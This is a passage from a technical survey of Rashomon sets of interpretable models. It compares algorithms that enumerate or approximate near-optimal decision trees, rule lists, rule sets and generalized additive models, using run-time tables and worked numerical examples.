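| FICO credit risk | 10,459 | 17 | 0.01 | 3,842 | 81,000 |
| Bar-7 | 1,913 | 14 | 0.01 | 13 | 148,000 |
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 12 | 0.01 | 3 | 265,000 |
| Bar | 1,913 | 15 | 0.01 | 267 | 5.1 million |
| Coffee House | 3,816 | 15 | 0.01 | 82 | 11.9 million |
| Cheap Restaurant | 2,653 | 15 | 0.005 | 75 | 29 million |
| Expensive Restaurant | 1,417 | 15 | 0.01 | 316 | 440 million |

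The algorithm found more than 5,000 times as many trees on the Expensive Restaurant dataset as on FICO, in about a twelfth of the time, so most of the work on FICO must have gone into ruling trees out.

The size of the Rashomon set can depend more on the settings than on the dataset. With the lower penalty and wider tolerance described earlier, the set for COMPAS contains almost four million times as many trees as the table shows, and Xin and colleagues use that set as their example of one too large to fit in memory.

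The dependency graph can be very large even if the final set is small. Without a depth limit, the path to a node can require a yes for each feature, require a no, or ignore the feature, so p features allow up to 3ᵖ subproblems. That is about 14 million for 15 features and 2 × 10¹⁴ for 30. Pruning and merging reduce these numbers, but Heile and colleagues describe the time and memory of exact methods as exponential in the depth limit and the number of features. A depth limit of 4 reduces the maximum for 30 features to about 473,000 subproblems.

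Later tests confirm that TreeFARMS reaches its limits quickly. In *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) ran it on 30 datasets with 100 gigabytes of memory and five minutes for each run. TreeFARMS began to hit the time limit once they allowed trees deeper than 3. At depth 4, with sets of a million trees, it failed to finish on some datasets with more than 30 features. Five minutes is a strict limit, which two of the runs in the table above would have exceeded. But in the tests in *ArborEnum* (2026), TreeFARMS did not finish even on Bike, the dataset with the fewest yes/no features.

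The package's PyPI page recommends setting a depth limit and a leaf penalty above 0.02 for faster runs. The package counts a single leaf as depth 1, so a depth limit of 5 allows at most four splits in a row. Raising the penalty also changes the Rashomon set, favouring smaller trees.

### Balanced accuracy and F1-score

Accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is rare. If 5% of borrowers default, a single leaf that predicts "no default" for everyone is 95% accurate but identifies no defaulters. Balanced accuracy gives both outcomes equal weight. The corresponding loss is the average of the false positive rate (FPR, the share of actual negatives that the tree gets wrong) and the false negative rate (FNR, the share of actual positives that it gets wrong). The single leaf has an FPR of 0 and an FNR of 1, so its balanced loss is 0.5.

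TreeFARMS searches by ordinary accuracy, but Xin and colleagues prove that a wide enough accuracy set contains the whole Rashomon set for balanced accuracy. The user can therefore enumerate the accuracy set, compute the balanced objective of each tree and keep those that qualify. Let δ be the highest balanced objective allowed, including the leaf penalty, and let q_max and q_min be the shares of the commoner and the rarer outcome. The accuracy set contains every tree that qualifies if its threshold satisfies

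θ ≥ min( 2 · q_max · δ, q_max + (2δ − 1) · q_min + (1 − 2 · q_min) · λ · 2ᵈ )

where d is the depth limit and 2ᵈ is the largest number of leaves a tree can have. The second expression can be the smaller one only if δ is above 0.5. For any useful δ, the condition is simply θ ≥ 2 · q_max · δ.

The proof of this simpler condition is short. A tree's ordinary error rate is its FPR times the share of negatives plus its FNR times the share of positives. Neither share exceeds q_max, so the error rate is at most q_max · (FPR + FNR). For a tree with H leaves that meets the balanced threshold, FPR + FNR is at most 2(δ − λH). Its accuracy objective is therefore at most

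2 · q_max · (δ − λH) + λH = 2 · q_max · δ − (2 · q_max − 1) · λH

Since q_max is at least 0.5, the last term can only lower the total, so the total is at most 2 · q_max · δ.

If the outcomes are equally common, θ = δ is enough. If 80% of cases are negative and δ is 0.25, θ must be 0.40. With a leaf penalty of 0.01, a single leaf has an accuracy objective of 0.21, so the best tree scores 0.21 or less and the tolerance must be at least 90%, compared with 10% for the sets in the table of run times. The method therefore needs the most computation for unbalanced data, where balanced accuracy is most useful.

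In their experiments, Xin and colleagues found the most accurate tree, computed its balanced objective and derived δ from it. This ensured that the balanced set was not empty. In one example, the most accurate tree was a single leaf, while a tree with six leaves had the best balanced objective. Many other trees also beat the single leaf on this measure. In other examples, the same tree was best by both measures.

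A similar result covers the F1-score, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the tree predicts correctly. The full condition has several cases, but if δ is below about 0.41, a threshold of θ = 2δ / (1 + δ) is sufficient, which is 0.33 for δ = 0.2. The package can also output a set for AUC, but Xin and colleagues prove no such condition for it.

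These guarantees cover only trees that TreeFARMS considers, and the rule that each leaf predicts its more common outcome is a serious restriction here. Suppose 10 of 100 cases are positive, and one question puts 8 positives and 20 negatives in one leaf, and 2 positives and 70 negatives in the other. Predicting positive in the first leaf and negative in the second gives an FPR of 20/90 and an FNR of 2/10, for a balanced loss of 0.21. But negatives are more common in both leaves, so the extraction procedure labels both negative, treats the question as a trivial split and skips it. This tree would be missing from the balanced set no matter how high the accuracy threshold was.

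## Listing models from best to worst

TreeFARMS needs a tolerance or threshold before it can enumerate a set, and a suitable value is hard to guess. Arslan and colleagues measured how wide the tolerance must be to admit a given number of trees, using a depth limit of 4 and a leaf penalty of 0.01. The table shows some of their results.

| Dataset | 10 trees | 1,000 trees | 1,000,000 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
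| Hypothyroid | 16% | 34% | 58% |
| Congressional votes | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Monk1 | 0% | 29% | 57% |
| SPECT heart scans | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 1% | 4% | 10% |

A tolerance of 16% admits about ten trees on the hypothyroid data and more than a million on the heart scans. A user who guesses the tolerance too low gets too few models, while too high a guess may make the program run out of time or memory.

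Stopping TreeFARMS early does not help much, because it does not search in order of the objective and can sort its trees only after finding all of them. In the examples that Arslan and colleagues plot, a user reading the unsorted output may have to go through nearly the whole set to find every tree in the best fifth of objective values. If an algorithm instead lists models from best to worst, the user can stop after 100 and know that they are the best 100.

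### Rule lists and rule sets

Some of the earliest work on ordered listing dealt with two relatives of the decision tree. A *rule list* is a chain of if-then rules that the user tries in order. The first condition that a case meets determines the prediction, and a default covers the cases that meet none. A *rule set* has no order. It predicts the positive outcome for any case that meets at least one of its conditions, and the negative outcome for all others. Here is one of each, learned from the COMPAS data on rearrest:

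- **Rule list:** if the person is male and has juvenile offences, predict rearrest; otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest; otherwise, predict no rearrest.
- **Rule set:** predict rearrest if the person is male and faces a felony charge, or if the person has more than three prior offences.

Both examples come from *Approximate and Exact Enumeration of Rule Models* (Hara and Ishihata, 2018). Like the other researchers in this area, Hara and Ishihata choose conditions from a fixed set, which a pattern-mining program builds by collecting combinations of features that are common in the data. A claim to have found all good rule lists therefore covers only lists whose conditions come from that set.

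To list rule lists in order, Hara and Ishihata repeatedly run CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best rule list and proves that it is the best. Suppose the best list uses conditions A and B. Their method outputs this list, runs CORELS once without A and once without B, and puts both results in a queue. It outputs the better of the two next, then removes that list's conditions in the same way. It doesn't try removing conditions that a list doesn't use, because CORELS would return the same list again.

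The output is in exact order, but it covers only part of the Rashomon set. CORELS always returns the best list it can build from the conditions it receives, so a list can appear only if no better list uses the same conditions or some of them. This excludes lists that apply the same conditions in a slightly worse order, and lists with an extra condition that reduces the error by less than its penalty. Many of these lists would be within the tolerance. On COMPAS, with 155 candidate conditions, the queue was empty after 40 lists.

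For rule sets, Hara and Ishihata cap the number of rules and score each set by the share of positive cases it covers. Their exact search lists rule sets from best to worst, but includes only those that no additional rule could improve. A faster version uses a greedy solver that reaches at least 63% of the best possible score, so a rule set may appear ahead of a better one. On a mushroom dataset, the two versions shared 40 of their first 50 rule sets. Four different rule sets covered every poisonous mushroom in the training data.

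Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024) object in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* that this score ignores false positives. Hara and Ishihata limit false positives only indirectly, through their choice of candidate conditions. For the mushroom data, they admitted a condition only if more than 90% of the mushrooms that met it were poisonous.

### Enumerating all rule lists

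CorelsEnum, the algorithm in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (Mata, Kanamori and Arimura, 2022), gives up best-to-worst order so that it can output the whole set. It builds lists one rule at a time and outputs every list whose error rate is within a fixed number of percentage points of that of a reference list from CORELS. It abandons a partial list once the rules already in it make too many errors, and it skips rules that match too few cases. If neighbouring rules make the same prediction, it keeps only one ordering of them, since the others would give identical results. CorelsEnum does not need to store the lists it has already output, so its memory use does not grow with the size of the set.

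Mata and colleagues tested CorelsEnum on COMPAS with 64 candidate conditions, allowing at most two conditions and a default in each list. It found 23,354 lists in 1,058 seconds. Hara and Ishihata's method had found 40 when Mata and colleagues stopped it after about 6,000 seconds. Mata and colleagues present this as a difference in speed, but the older method may already have found every list it could. Its original run on COMPAS also ended at 40 lists, with the same penalty and more candidate conditions.

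Many of the 23,354 lists in the set are poor models. The set contains 71% of the 32,768 combinations of conditions and predictions that the settings allow. The reference list is wrong about 34.8% of the training cases, and predicting that nobody will be rearrested is wrong about 44.8%, so the tolerance of 15 percentage points admits lists that are worse than this constant prediction. The set more than doubled, from 5,679 to 11,446 lists, when the tolerance rose from 9 to 10 points and let in lists that are no better than the constant prediction. But even with a tolerance of one point, at least one list in the set made a different prediction from the reference list for 29% of people.

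Each condition added to a list multiplies the number of combinations by 128, because there are 64 conditions and two possible predictions. At the same rate, lists with three conditions would take about 38 hours.

### Enumerating, counting and sampling rule sets

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that rule sets are harder to enumerate than lists or trees, because lists and trees have more structure that a search can use to exclude candidates. With 50 candidate rules, there are about 10¹⁵ possible rule sets. Their objective is the error rate plus a penalty λ for each rule, and the user supplies the threshold θ directly.

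The exact algorithm BBenum adds rules in a fixed order so it generates each rule set only once. Adding a rule can never remove a false positive, so BBenum abandons a rule set once its false positives and penalty together exceed the threshold. The output is complete, but BBenum searches small rule sets before large ones rather than going from best to worst.

One of BBenum's other pruning rules is wrong as printed. It limits a rule set to (θ − b) / λ rules, where b is the share of false positives plus the penalty for the rules so far. Because b already includes that penalty, the formula counts it twice. Suppose λ is 0.1, θ is 0.5, and a set of three rules has no false positives but misses positive cases that make up 10% of the data. Its objective is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so it belongs in the Rashomon set, but the formula allows only (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.1 = 2 rules. The software may use a correct version,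 because its counts agreed with those of a general-purpose constraint solver on four small problems.

If the Rashomon set is too large to list, ApproxCount can estimate its size. It imposes random parity conditions on the rule sets, for example that a set must contain an odd number of the rules 2, 5 and 7. Each condition divides the candidates roughly in half, so ten conditions create 1,024 cells. ApproxCount lists the members of the Rashomon set in one cell and multiplies the count by the number of cells. If it finds 12, the estimate is 12,288. It repeats this with new random conditions and returns the median estimate. A companion algorithm, ApproxSample, picks a random member from a random cell, which gives every member almost the same chance of being picked.

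ApproxCount lets the user choose how accurate the count must be and with what probability. Ciaperoni and colleagues tested it with a setting that guaranteed a count within a factor of 1.2 with a probability of only 10%. It was still exact on three of the four small problems and returned 2,810 instead of 2,807 on the other. BBsts, which extends a random selection of partial rule sets in stages, is usually faster on large problems but has no guarantee at practical settings. Its estimate for the set of 2,807 was 2,465.

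BBenum solved each of these small problems, which had 30 candidate rules, in less than 0.1 seconds. When the threshold was low, it was often faster than ApproxCount even with more candidate rules. As the threshold rises, the set grows exponentially and ApproxCount becomes much faster than BBenum. However, the thresholds in this comparison were very loose. On COMPAS they ranged from 0.5 to 1.1, while predicting that nobody will be rearrested has an objective of about 0.45. The tests measure how the algorithms perform on large sets, but most of the models in those sets would be of little use.

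Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues write in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) that exact methods for rule-based models tend to scale poorly with the tolerance, the number of candidate rules and the number of rules allowed in a model.

### SORTD and the next-best tree

For sparse decision trees, an algorithm can provide both the order and the whole set. Arslan and colleagues call theirs SORTD, for "Sorted Rashomon Sets of Trees using Dynamic Programming". It works in two phases:

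1. An existing solver, STreeD, finds the best tree and stores the best subtree for each subproblem that it solves along the way.
2. SORTD adds the next-best tree, again and again, until it reaches the tolerance or the number of trees that the user has chosen.

In the second phase, SORTD keeps a list of subtrees for each subproblem, sorted from best to worst. The next entry may be a leaf or a subtree that starts with any of the available questions. SORTD compares the best unused candidate for each of these options and adds the one with the lowest objective. To find the next subtree for a question, it may have to extend the lists for the two groups of data points that the question creates. It extends lists only when needed, so most of them stay short.

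Suppose a question divides the data points into two groups. The left group has subtrees with objectives of 0.10 and 0.40, and the right group has subtrees at 0.10 and 0.32. If these figures include the leaf penalties, the objective of each combination is simply the sum. SORTD starts by pairing the best subtree on each side, then proceeds as follows:

| Pair taken (left + right) | Objective | Pairs added to the queue | Objectives now in the queue |
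|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 + 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.32 and 0.40 + 0.10 | 0.42, 0.50 |
| 0.10 + 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.40 + 0.32 | 0.50, 0.72 |
| 0.40 + 0.10 | 0.50 | none | 0.72 |
| 0.40 + 0.32 | 0.72 | none | empty |

Each time SORTD takes a pair, it forms up to two new ones by moving one place down either the left or the right list. It adds them to the queue, then takes the queued pair with the lowest sum. SORTD can reach the pair 0.40 + 0.32 in two ways, so it records the pairs it has already formed and adds this one only once.

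The order is correct because moving down either list never reduces the sum. Any pair not yet in the queue is therefore no better than some pair already in it. Two lists of 1,000 entries form a million pairs, but finding the best ten requires at most the first ten entries of each list.

The subproblem's list also includes subtrees from the other sources. If a second question yields subtrees with objectives of 0.35 and 0.60, and a single leaf has an objective of 0.45, the merged list is 0.20, 0.35, 0.42, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.72. SORTD passes these subtrees up to the next level in that order.

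Like TreeFARMS, SORTD stores subtrees with equal objectives as a group. It outputs a whole group at once, so a user who asks for ten trees may receive many more if some have equal objectives. Wherever the user stops, the trees output so far form a complete Rashomon set for a narrower tolerance. Arslan and colleagues call this "anytime" behaviour, but it begins only after STreeD has found the best tree, which can take a long time.

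### A shortcut for trees of depth two

When at most two levels of questions remain, SORTD switches to a faster routine, which it adapts from an algorithm for finding a single best tree. To calculate a leaf's errors, the routine needs only the number of positive and negative cases that reach the leaf. In a tree of depth two, the answers to at most two questions determine which cases those are. The routine therefore counts, separately for each outcome, how many cases have each feature and how many have each pair of features. It gets the other numbers by subtraction:

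count(A and not B) = count(A) − count(A and B)

Suppose 26 malignant and 14 benign lesions have an irregular shape. Of these, 22 malignant and 4 benign lesions are in patients aged 60 or over, which leaves 4 malignant and 10 benign lesions in younger patients. If a tree splits on shape and then age, the leaf for older patients with irregular lesions predicts malignant and the leaf for younger patients with irregular lesions predicts benign. Each leaf makes 4 errors. The program can work this out without dividing the dataset again.

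With 30 features, counts for only 435 pairs are enough to score all 25,230 trees with one split at the top and one on each side. Under a depth limit of 4, SORTD needs its slower general procedure only for the top two levels. If the user requests a limited number of trees, the routine also starts with a low limit on the objective and raises it only when the search needs more subtrees.

### Other objectives

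SORTD can use objectives other than the error rate. In theory, the objective must rank any two subtrees, and SORTD must be able to calculate it separately for the two sides of a question and then combine the results. The current software can only combine them by adding. Balanced accuracy should qualify in principle, because each false positive and each false negative adds a fixed amount to the loss. Searching on it directly would avoid the very wide accuracy set that TreeFARMS needs for this measure. The F1-score does not qualify, because it is a ratio calculated over the whole dataset. SORTD can, however, apply some further criteria, including fairness, to trees it has already listed.

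Arslan and colleagues demonstrate this flexibility with regression trees, which predict a number instead of a category. Each leaf predicts the average outcome of its cases, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes. With a limit of a million trees and 300 seconds, SORTD finished on 11 of 12 datasets at depth 4 and on 9 at depth 5. A household dataset with more than two million cases took 53 seconds at depth 4.

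Regression is slower than classification, probably because squared errors can take many more values than counts of mistakes, so grouping saves less work. To create larger groups, SORTD treats values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.0001, so the order is exact only to about that precision.

### Speed and memory

Arslan and colleagues compared SORTD with TreeFARMS on the 30 datasets mentioned earlier, which have 10 to 92 yes/no features, with the same limit of 300 seconds per run. They varied the depth limit, the leaf penalty and the size of the set, from ten trees to a million. For each target size, they used SORTD to find the tolerance, then gave that tolerance to both algorithms. The next table shows average times in seconds for a leaf penalty of 0.01.

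| Dataset | Features | TreeFARMS, depth 4 | SORTD, depth 4 | TreeFARMS, depth 5 | SORTD, depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
| FICO credit risk | 17 | 5 | under 1 | 37 | 3 |
| Chess endgames | 38 | 46 | under 1 | over 300 | 11 |
| Yeast | 46 | 189 | under 1 | over 300 | 13 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 57 | 198 | 8 | 224 | 117 |
| Haberman (cancer survival) | 92 | over 300 | 3 | over 300 | 133 |

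Arslan and colleagues report that SORTD is up to two orders of magnitude faster than TreeFARMS and uses about a tenth of the memory. At this penalty, SORTD was on average 69 times as fast at depth 4 and 25 times as fast at depth 5. These averages understate the speed-up because they count every TreeFARMS run that timed out as 300 seconds. When Arslan and colleagues allowed an hour for the cases that had timed out, SORTD was on average about 330 times as fast on them at depth 4 and 200 times as fast at depth 5. TreeFARMS used on average 21 times as much memory as SORTD at depth 4 and 30 times as much at depth 5.

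SORTD's advantage over TreeFARMS is smaller when the leaf penalty is high, since a high penalty rules out most large trees and makes the search easier for both algorithms. With a penalty of 0.1, SORTD was 16 times as fast at depth 4 and 6 times as fast at depth 5. On HTRU2 at depth 5, SORTD took 51 seconds and 5 gigabytes on average, compared with 35 seconds and 2 gigabytes for TreeFARMS. Arslan and colleagues write that SORTD always used less than 1 gigabyte of memory, but their table contradicts this.

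The choice of datasets may also favour SORTD. Arslan and colleagues left out four datasets that exceeded the memory limit during the search for the right tolerances. They explain that the search had to start with a very high threshold because the right one was unknown. A user who specifies only a number of trees does not know the right tolerance either, so they may still need to set a rough upper limit on it.

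Arslan and colleagues acknowledge that SORTD accepts only yes/no features, so the user must binarize continuous measurements first. They also acknowledge that enumeration will still become intractable as the depth limit, the dataset or the number of trees grows, because finding even one best tree is NP-hard.

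## Generalized additive models

The Rashomon set of a GAM is a continuous region, so an algorithm can't list its members, as TreeFARMS and SORTD do for decision trees, and has to describe the region instead. Researchers use an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that is an ellipse when there are only two coefficients. A centre and a matrix define the ellipsoid, and a computer can search it for a model with a particular property in a fraction of a second. The ellipsoid is exact for squared error but approximate for the logistic loss, which most GAM classifiers use.

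### Squared loss

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. It minimizes the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients. Let ω̂ be the best vector of coefficients and ω any other. The objective is quadratic and its slope at ω̂ is zero, so moving from ω̂ to ω raises it by exactly (ω − ω̂)ᵀ(XᵀX + λI)(ω − ω̂). Here X is the data table, with one row for each case and one column for each feature, and I is the identity matrix. Semenova and colleagues use this to write the Rashomon set as

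(ω − ω̂)ᵀ (XᵀX + λI) (ω − ω̂) ≤ δ

where δ is the slack, the distance between the best objective and the threshold. This is an ellipsoid centred on the best model.

Correlated features stretch the ellipse of near-optimal coefficients. If two standardized features have a correlation of 0.9 and there is no penalty, the ellipse is 4.4 times as long as it is wide. Moving along its long axis raises one coefficient and lowers the other, which hardly changes the predictions because the features rise and fall together. If one column gives age in years and another gives it in days, the ellipse extends infinitely in that direction unless the penalty weight λ is above zero.

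The outcomes do not appear in the matrix, so they determine where the ellipsoid lies but not its shape. Semenova and colleagues point out that its volume does not depend on them either, which holds for a fixed δ. With a fractional tolerance, δ is a share of the best objective, so the outcomes also affect the ellipsoid's size.

The same formula covers additive regression, where each feature has a curve instead of a single coefficient. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) builds each curve as a weighted sum of fixed building blocks, such as splines (smooth pieces of polynomials). The curves may bend, but the prediction is still linear in the weights. Each building block can therefore be treated as a new column of the data table, and the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid in the weights. For any weighted sum of coefficients, aᵀω, the lowest and highest values in the set are

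aᵀω̂ ± √(δ · aᵀA⁻¹a)

where A is the matrix that defines the ellipsoid. A prediction is such a sum, so its range takes one line to compute.

*Partial Order in Chaos* applies this to the prices of 1,446 houses, with 15 features and a tolerance equivalent to an extra 200 dollars of error. For the cheapest house, which sold for 52,000 dollars, the good models' predictions ranged from 40,000 to 83,000 dollars. For a house that sold for 466,000 dollars, they ranged from 350,000 to 415,000, so every prediction was at least 51,000 dollars too low. The range measures how much good models' predictions differ, and the true value can lie outside it.

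### What changes with logistic loss

For a GAM with fixed steps, the logistic loss is a convex function of the step heights, so the Rashomon set is also convex, which means that averaging the heights of two members always gives another member. But the loss is not quadratic, and no formula describes the set's boundary.

The curvature of the loss changes with the coefficients. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, as XᵀWX + λI. This is the ridge matrix with each case weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. The weight is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.09 when p is 0.9. Changing the coefficients changes the probabilities, and therefore the weights and the Hessian.

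For a model with only an intercept, fitted to 100 cases of which 90 are positive, the best intercept is 2.20, which gives every case a probability of 90% and an average loss of 0.325. With a slack of 0.02, a quadratic based on the curvature at that point allows the intercept to move by 0.67 in either direction. The actual limits are 0.61 downwards and 0.73 upwards. The quadratic therefore includes some models whose loss is too high and misses others that qualify.

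### Fitting the ellipsoid

Zhong and colleagues start from the quadratic approximation and then correct it. They divide each continuous feature into bins and give each bin a coefficient, which is the height of its step. Their objective is the logistic loss plus the two penalties described earlier, one on the step heights and one on the number of steps.

The penalty on heights squares each height and weights it by the bin's share of the data. Raising a whole shape function by any amount and lowering the intercept by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged, so without a penalty the set would be unbounded, as in the example of age in years and days. Among these equivalent versions of a shape function, the penalty is smallest for the one that averages zero over the data.

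The penalty on the number of steps, a fixed charge wherever neighbouring bins have different heights, breaks the Rashomon set into separate regions, one for each support, meaning each choice of steps. Within one support the number of steps is constant, so this penalty drops out of the comparison and the region is convex. Zhong and colleagues find the best model for that support, ω*, and its Hessian H. Their first ellipsoid is

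½ (ω − ω*)ᵀ H (ω − ω*) ≤ θ − Obj(ω*)

Suppose there are two step heights and H is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. If the best objective is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.42, the slack is 0.02. Changing only the first height by x raises the objective by 2x², which reaches 0.02 when x is 0.1. Changing only the second by y raises it by y²/2, which reaches 0.02 when y is 0.2, so the ellipse has half-axes of 0.1 and 0.2. The data constrain the first height more tightly, perhaps because more cases fall in its bin.

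Dividing H by twice the slack gives a matrix Q, here with entries 100 and 25, and the ellipsoid becomes (ω − ω_c)ᵀQ(ω − ω_c) ≤ 1, where ω_c is its centre. An optimization then adjusts both Q and ω_c to minimize

det(Q)^(1/(2m)) + C · average of max(Obj(ω) − θ, 0)

where m is the number of coefficients. The determinant falls as the ellipsoid grows, so the first term rewards volume. The average is over models drawn at random from the current ellipsoid. Members of the true set add nothing to it, while any other model adds the amount by which it exceeds the threshold. With C set to 500, the ellipsoid can grow only where very few of its points fall outside the true set.

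To draw a model, the program picks a random point in a sphere, then stretches and shifts it according to Q and ω_c. This lets it calculate how a small change in either would move each point, and it uses that gradient to adjust them over 1,000 steps. In the intercept example, the ideal result would be centred 0.06 above the best model's intercept and span exactly the range between the two limits. With more coefficients, an ellipsoid can't match the boundary everywhere, so the optimization produces a large one that lies almost entirely inside it.

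### Merging bins to reach other supports

The ellipsoid covers a single choice of steps. Zhong and colleagues reach others by merging neighbouring bins, which removes the steps between them. Two merged bins must have the same height, and the models that satisfy this condition form a plane in the space of coefficients. The intersection of this plane with the ellipsoid is a smaller ellipsoid, which a program can calculate directly.

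Take the ellipse from the example and put its centre at (0.3, 0.1). If both heights equal w, the condition for membership is

100(w − 0.3)² + 25(w − 0.1)² ≤ 1

The left side is smallest at the weighted average of the two heights, (100 × 0.3 + 25 × 0.1) / 125 = 0.26, where it equals 0.8. This is 0.2 below the limit, so the merged bin's height can differ from the average by up to √(0.2 / 125) = 0.04, which allows any height from 0.22 to 0.30.

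If the centre were at (0.3, 0.05), the left side would be at least 1.25 and the plane would miss the ellipse. The formula for the range of a weighted sum shows that the difference between the two heights varies across the ellipse by up to 0.224 on either side of its value at the centre. The bins can merge only if that range includes zero, so the heights at the centre can differ by at most 0.224.

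Merging bins also removes a step penalty, so a merged model may qualify even if its loss is slightly too high for the original support. To avoid missing such models, the method first fits the large ellipsoid with a threshold raised by the penalties that merging will remove. It then cuts that ellipsoid once for each way of merging. With five features and 20 bins in total, there are 15 boundaries between neighbouring bins and 455 ways to remove three of them.

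Each cut took less than 0.001 seconds on average, while fitting a new ellipsoid to the same support took roughly 300 to 1,100 seconds. At those speeds, processing all 455 supports would take under half a second with cuts and at least 38 hours with new fits.

Zhong and colleagues checked the shortcut on up to 100 supports for each setting, keeping 90%, 80% or 70% of the bins. Precision was almost the same as for fresh fits. The volume ratios they report are also close to 1, but these compare average width in one direction, and small differences in width compound across dimensions. With 24 bins left on the FICO credit data, fresh ellipsoids were 1.29 times as wide as the shortcut's, so their volume was about 450 times as large. On COMPAS with 13 bins, a ratio of 1.20 corresponds to about 11 times the volume. When many bins merge, the plane probably passes close to the edge of the original ellipsoid,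 where a small error in the boundary removes much of the cross-section.

The shortcut can also return no models. On a diabetes dataset, every merger that Zhong and colleagues tried gave an empty result. The same happened on MIMIC-II, a dataset of intensive-care patients, when they merged 30% of the bins in 10,000 different ways. A good model with those steps may still exist, since part of the true set may lie outside the ellipsoid.

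Merging only removes steps, so it can't move a cut point or bring back a feature that the starting model left out. Zhong and colleagues get the starting model from FastSparse, an algorithm for fitting a single sparse GAM, using a weak penalty so that the model keeps more steps than they need. Merging still can't produce a good GAM with a cut point that FastSparse did not choose.

### Precision and recall

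The main tests use the diabetes, MIMIC-II, COMPAS and FICO datasets and fix one support for each. Zhong and colleagues compared their ellipsoid with four alternatives:

- the Hessian ellipsoid before optimization;
- a sphere;
- an ellipsoid around 2,000 logistic regressions, each fitted to a random sample of the data;
- an ellipsoid around 2,000 explainable boosting machines (GAMs that an algorithm builds from many small trees), fitted in the same way.

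At equal volume, the optimized ellipsoid had the highest precision on every dataset, and the Hessian ellipsoid came second. The two resampling methods did badly because models fitted to overlapping samples are too similar to reveal the shape of the set. A fifth candidate, Bayesian logistic regression, was still too slow after six hours.

The Hessian ellipsoid sometimes came close to the optimized one when the threshold was high. This is surprising, because a quadratic approximation should be most accurate near the best model. The Hessian ellipsoid requires no computation beyond fitting that model, so the optimization is most worthwhile when the threshold is low.

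These comparisons rank the methods by recall but do not measure the recall itself. Zhong and colleagues also report how far the ellipsoid must stretch in every direction before points on its surface fall outside the true set. At a tolerance of 1%, the stretch was between 2% and 11%, and they conclude that the ellipsoid "captures almost the whole Rashomon set". That conclusion is too strong, because the same stretch adds proportionally more volume when the model has more coefficients. The last column of the table shows the lowest recall consistent with each stretch if the model has 20 coefficients and precision is close to 100%.

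| Dataset | Cases | Seconds to fit | Stretch needed | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 10,459 | 119 | 2.0% | 67% |
| Diabetes | 768 | 13 | 7.9% | 22% |
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 85 | 8.7% | 19% |
| MIMIC-II | 24,508 | 390 | 11.1% | 12% |

Actual recall may be much higher, because the true set does not have to extend that far in every direction. But the published results do not rule out that the ellipsoid misses most of its volume on three of the four datasets. Even perfect recall would apply only to that one support.

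Many users care more about how far the ellipsoid reaches than about its volume, and the small stretches are reassuring on this point. If the boundary is at most 11% further out than the ellipsoid, the range of a coefficient is too narrow by at most about 11%, however much volume is missing. This is also relevant to the importance ranges that Zhong and colleagues compute from the ellipsoid.

### Monotone and hand-drawn curves

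An analyst may know that risk should only rise with a certain measurement, while the best GAM has a drop. To find a good model without the drop, the program minimizes (ω − ω_c)ᵀQ(ω − ω_c) subject to the condition that no step is lower than the one before. If the minimum is at most 1, the solution lies in the ellipsoid. In the two-bin example, the heights at the centre fall from 0.3 to 0.1. The closest model without a drop has both heights at 0.26, where the expression equals 0.8, so a good model without a drop exists.

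The user can also draw a curve, and the program finds the model in the ellipsoid whose heights have the smallest sum of squared differences from the drawing. Suppose the user wants both heights at 0.1. The expression is then 100 × 0.2² = 4, well outside the limit, and the closest model in the ellipse is (0.2, 0.1). Half of the drop remains, even though the ellipse contains completely flat models. A model can be close to the drawn heights without having the drawn shape, so a user who cares about the shape should impose it as a condition.

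Zhong and colleagues' examples show the same difference. In their GAM for diabetes, the curve for blood pressure jumps at a reading of about 60. When they required the curve to fall throughout, the program found a suitable model in 0.04 seconds. They then drew two curves without the jump, raising the steps to its left in one and levelling the steps on both sides in the other. Both drawings lay outside the ellipsoid, and the closest good models still had a small jump. They also drew a rising curve for body mass index, but the closest good model did not rise throughout.

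Other tools, such as GAM Changer, also let people edit the curves of a GAM, but they do not guarantee that the edited model still performs well. Choosing a model from the ellipsoid nearly guarantees good performance on the training data, and the program can check this by computing the objective of the model it returns. A failed search is less conclusive, because a suitable model may exist outside the ellipsoid or with different steps.

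Zhong and colleagues say that users can choose any model in the ellipsoid because all of them predict equally well on new data, but their results support this only for narrow tolerances. On COMPAS, the best model had a test accuracy of 69.6%, while randomly drawn models averaged 68.3% at a tolerance of 1% and 64.9% at 10%. On MIMIC-II, accuracy hardly changed, but AUC fell from 0.803 to 0.784 at the 10% tolerance. Random draws are a severe test because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ellipsoid is close to its surface. With 20 coefficients, half the models have at least 93% of the allowed increase in loss if the loss is close to quadratic.

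### A dip in the blood-oxygen curve

Random draws can also show whether a pattern in one curve recurs in other good models. The GAM for MIMIC-II predicts whether a patient will die in intensive care. One of its features, PFratio, measures how well the lungs move oxygen from the air into the blood. The curve for this feature has a deep, sudden dip at about 330, which a doctor might take for a discovery.

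Zhong and colleagues drew 10,000 models from the ellipsoid, and the dip appeared in 7,012 of them. In some of the others, the curve jumped upwards at the same point. The bin holds only 0.012% of the data, about three patients, so its height can change greatly with almost no effect on the loss.

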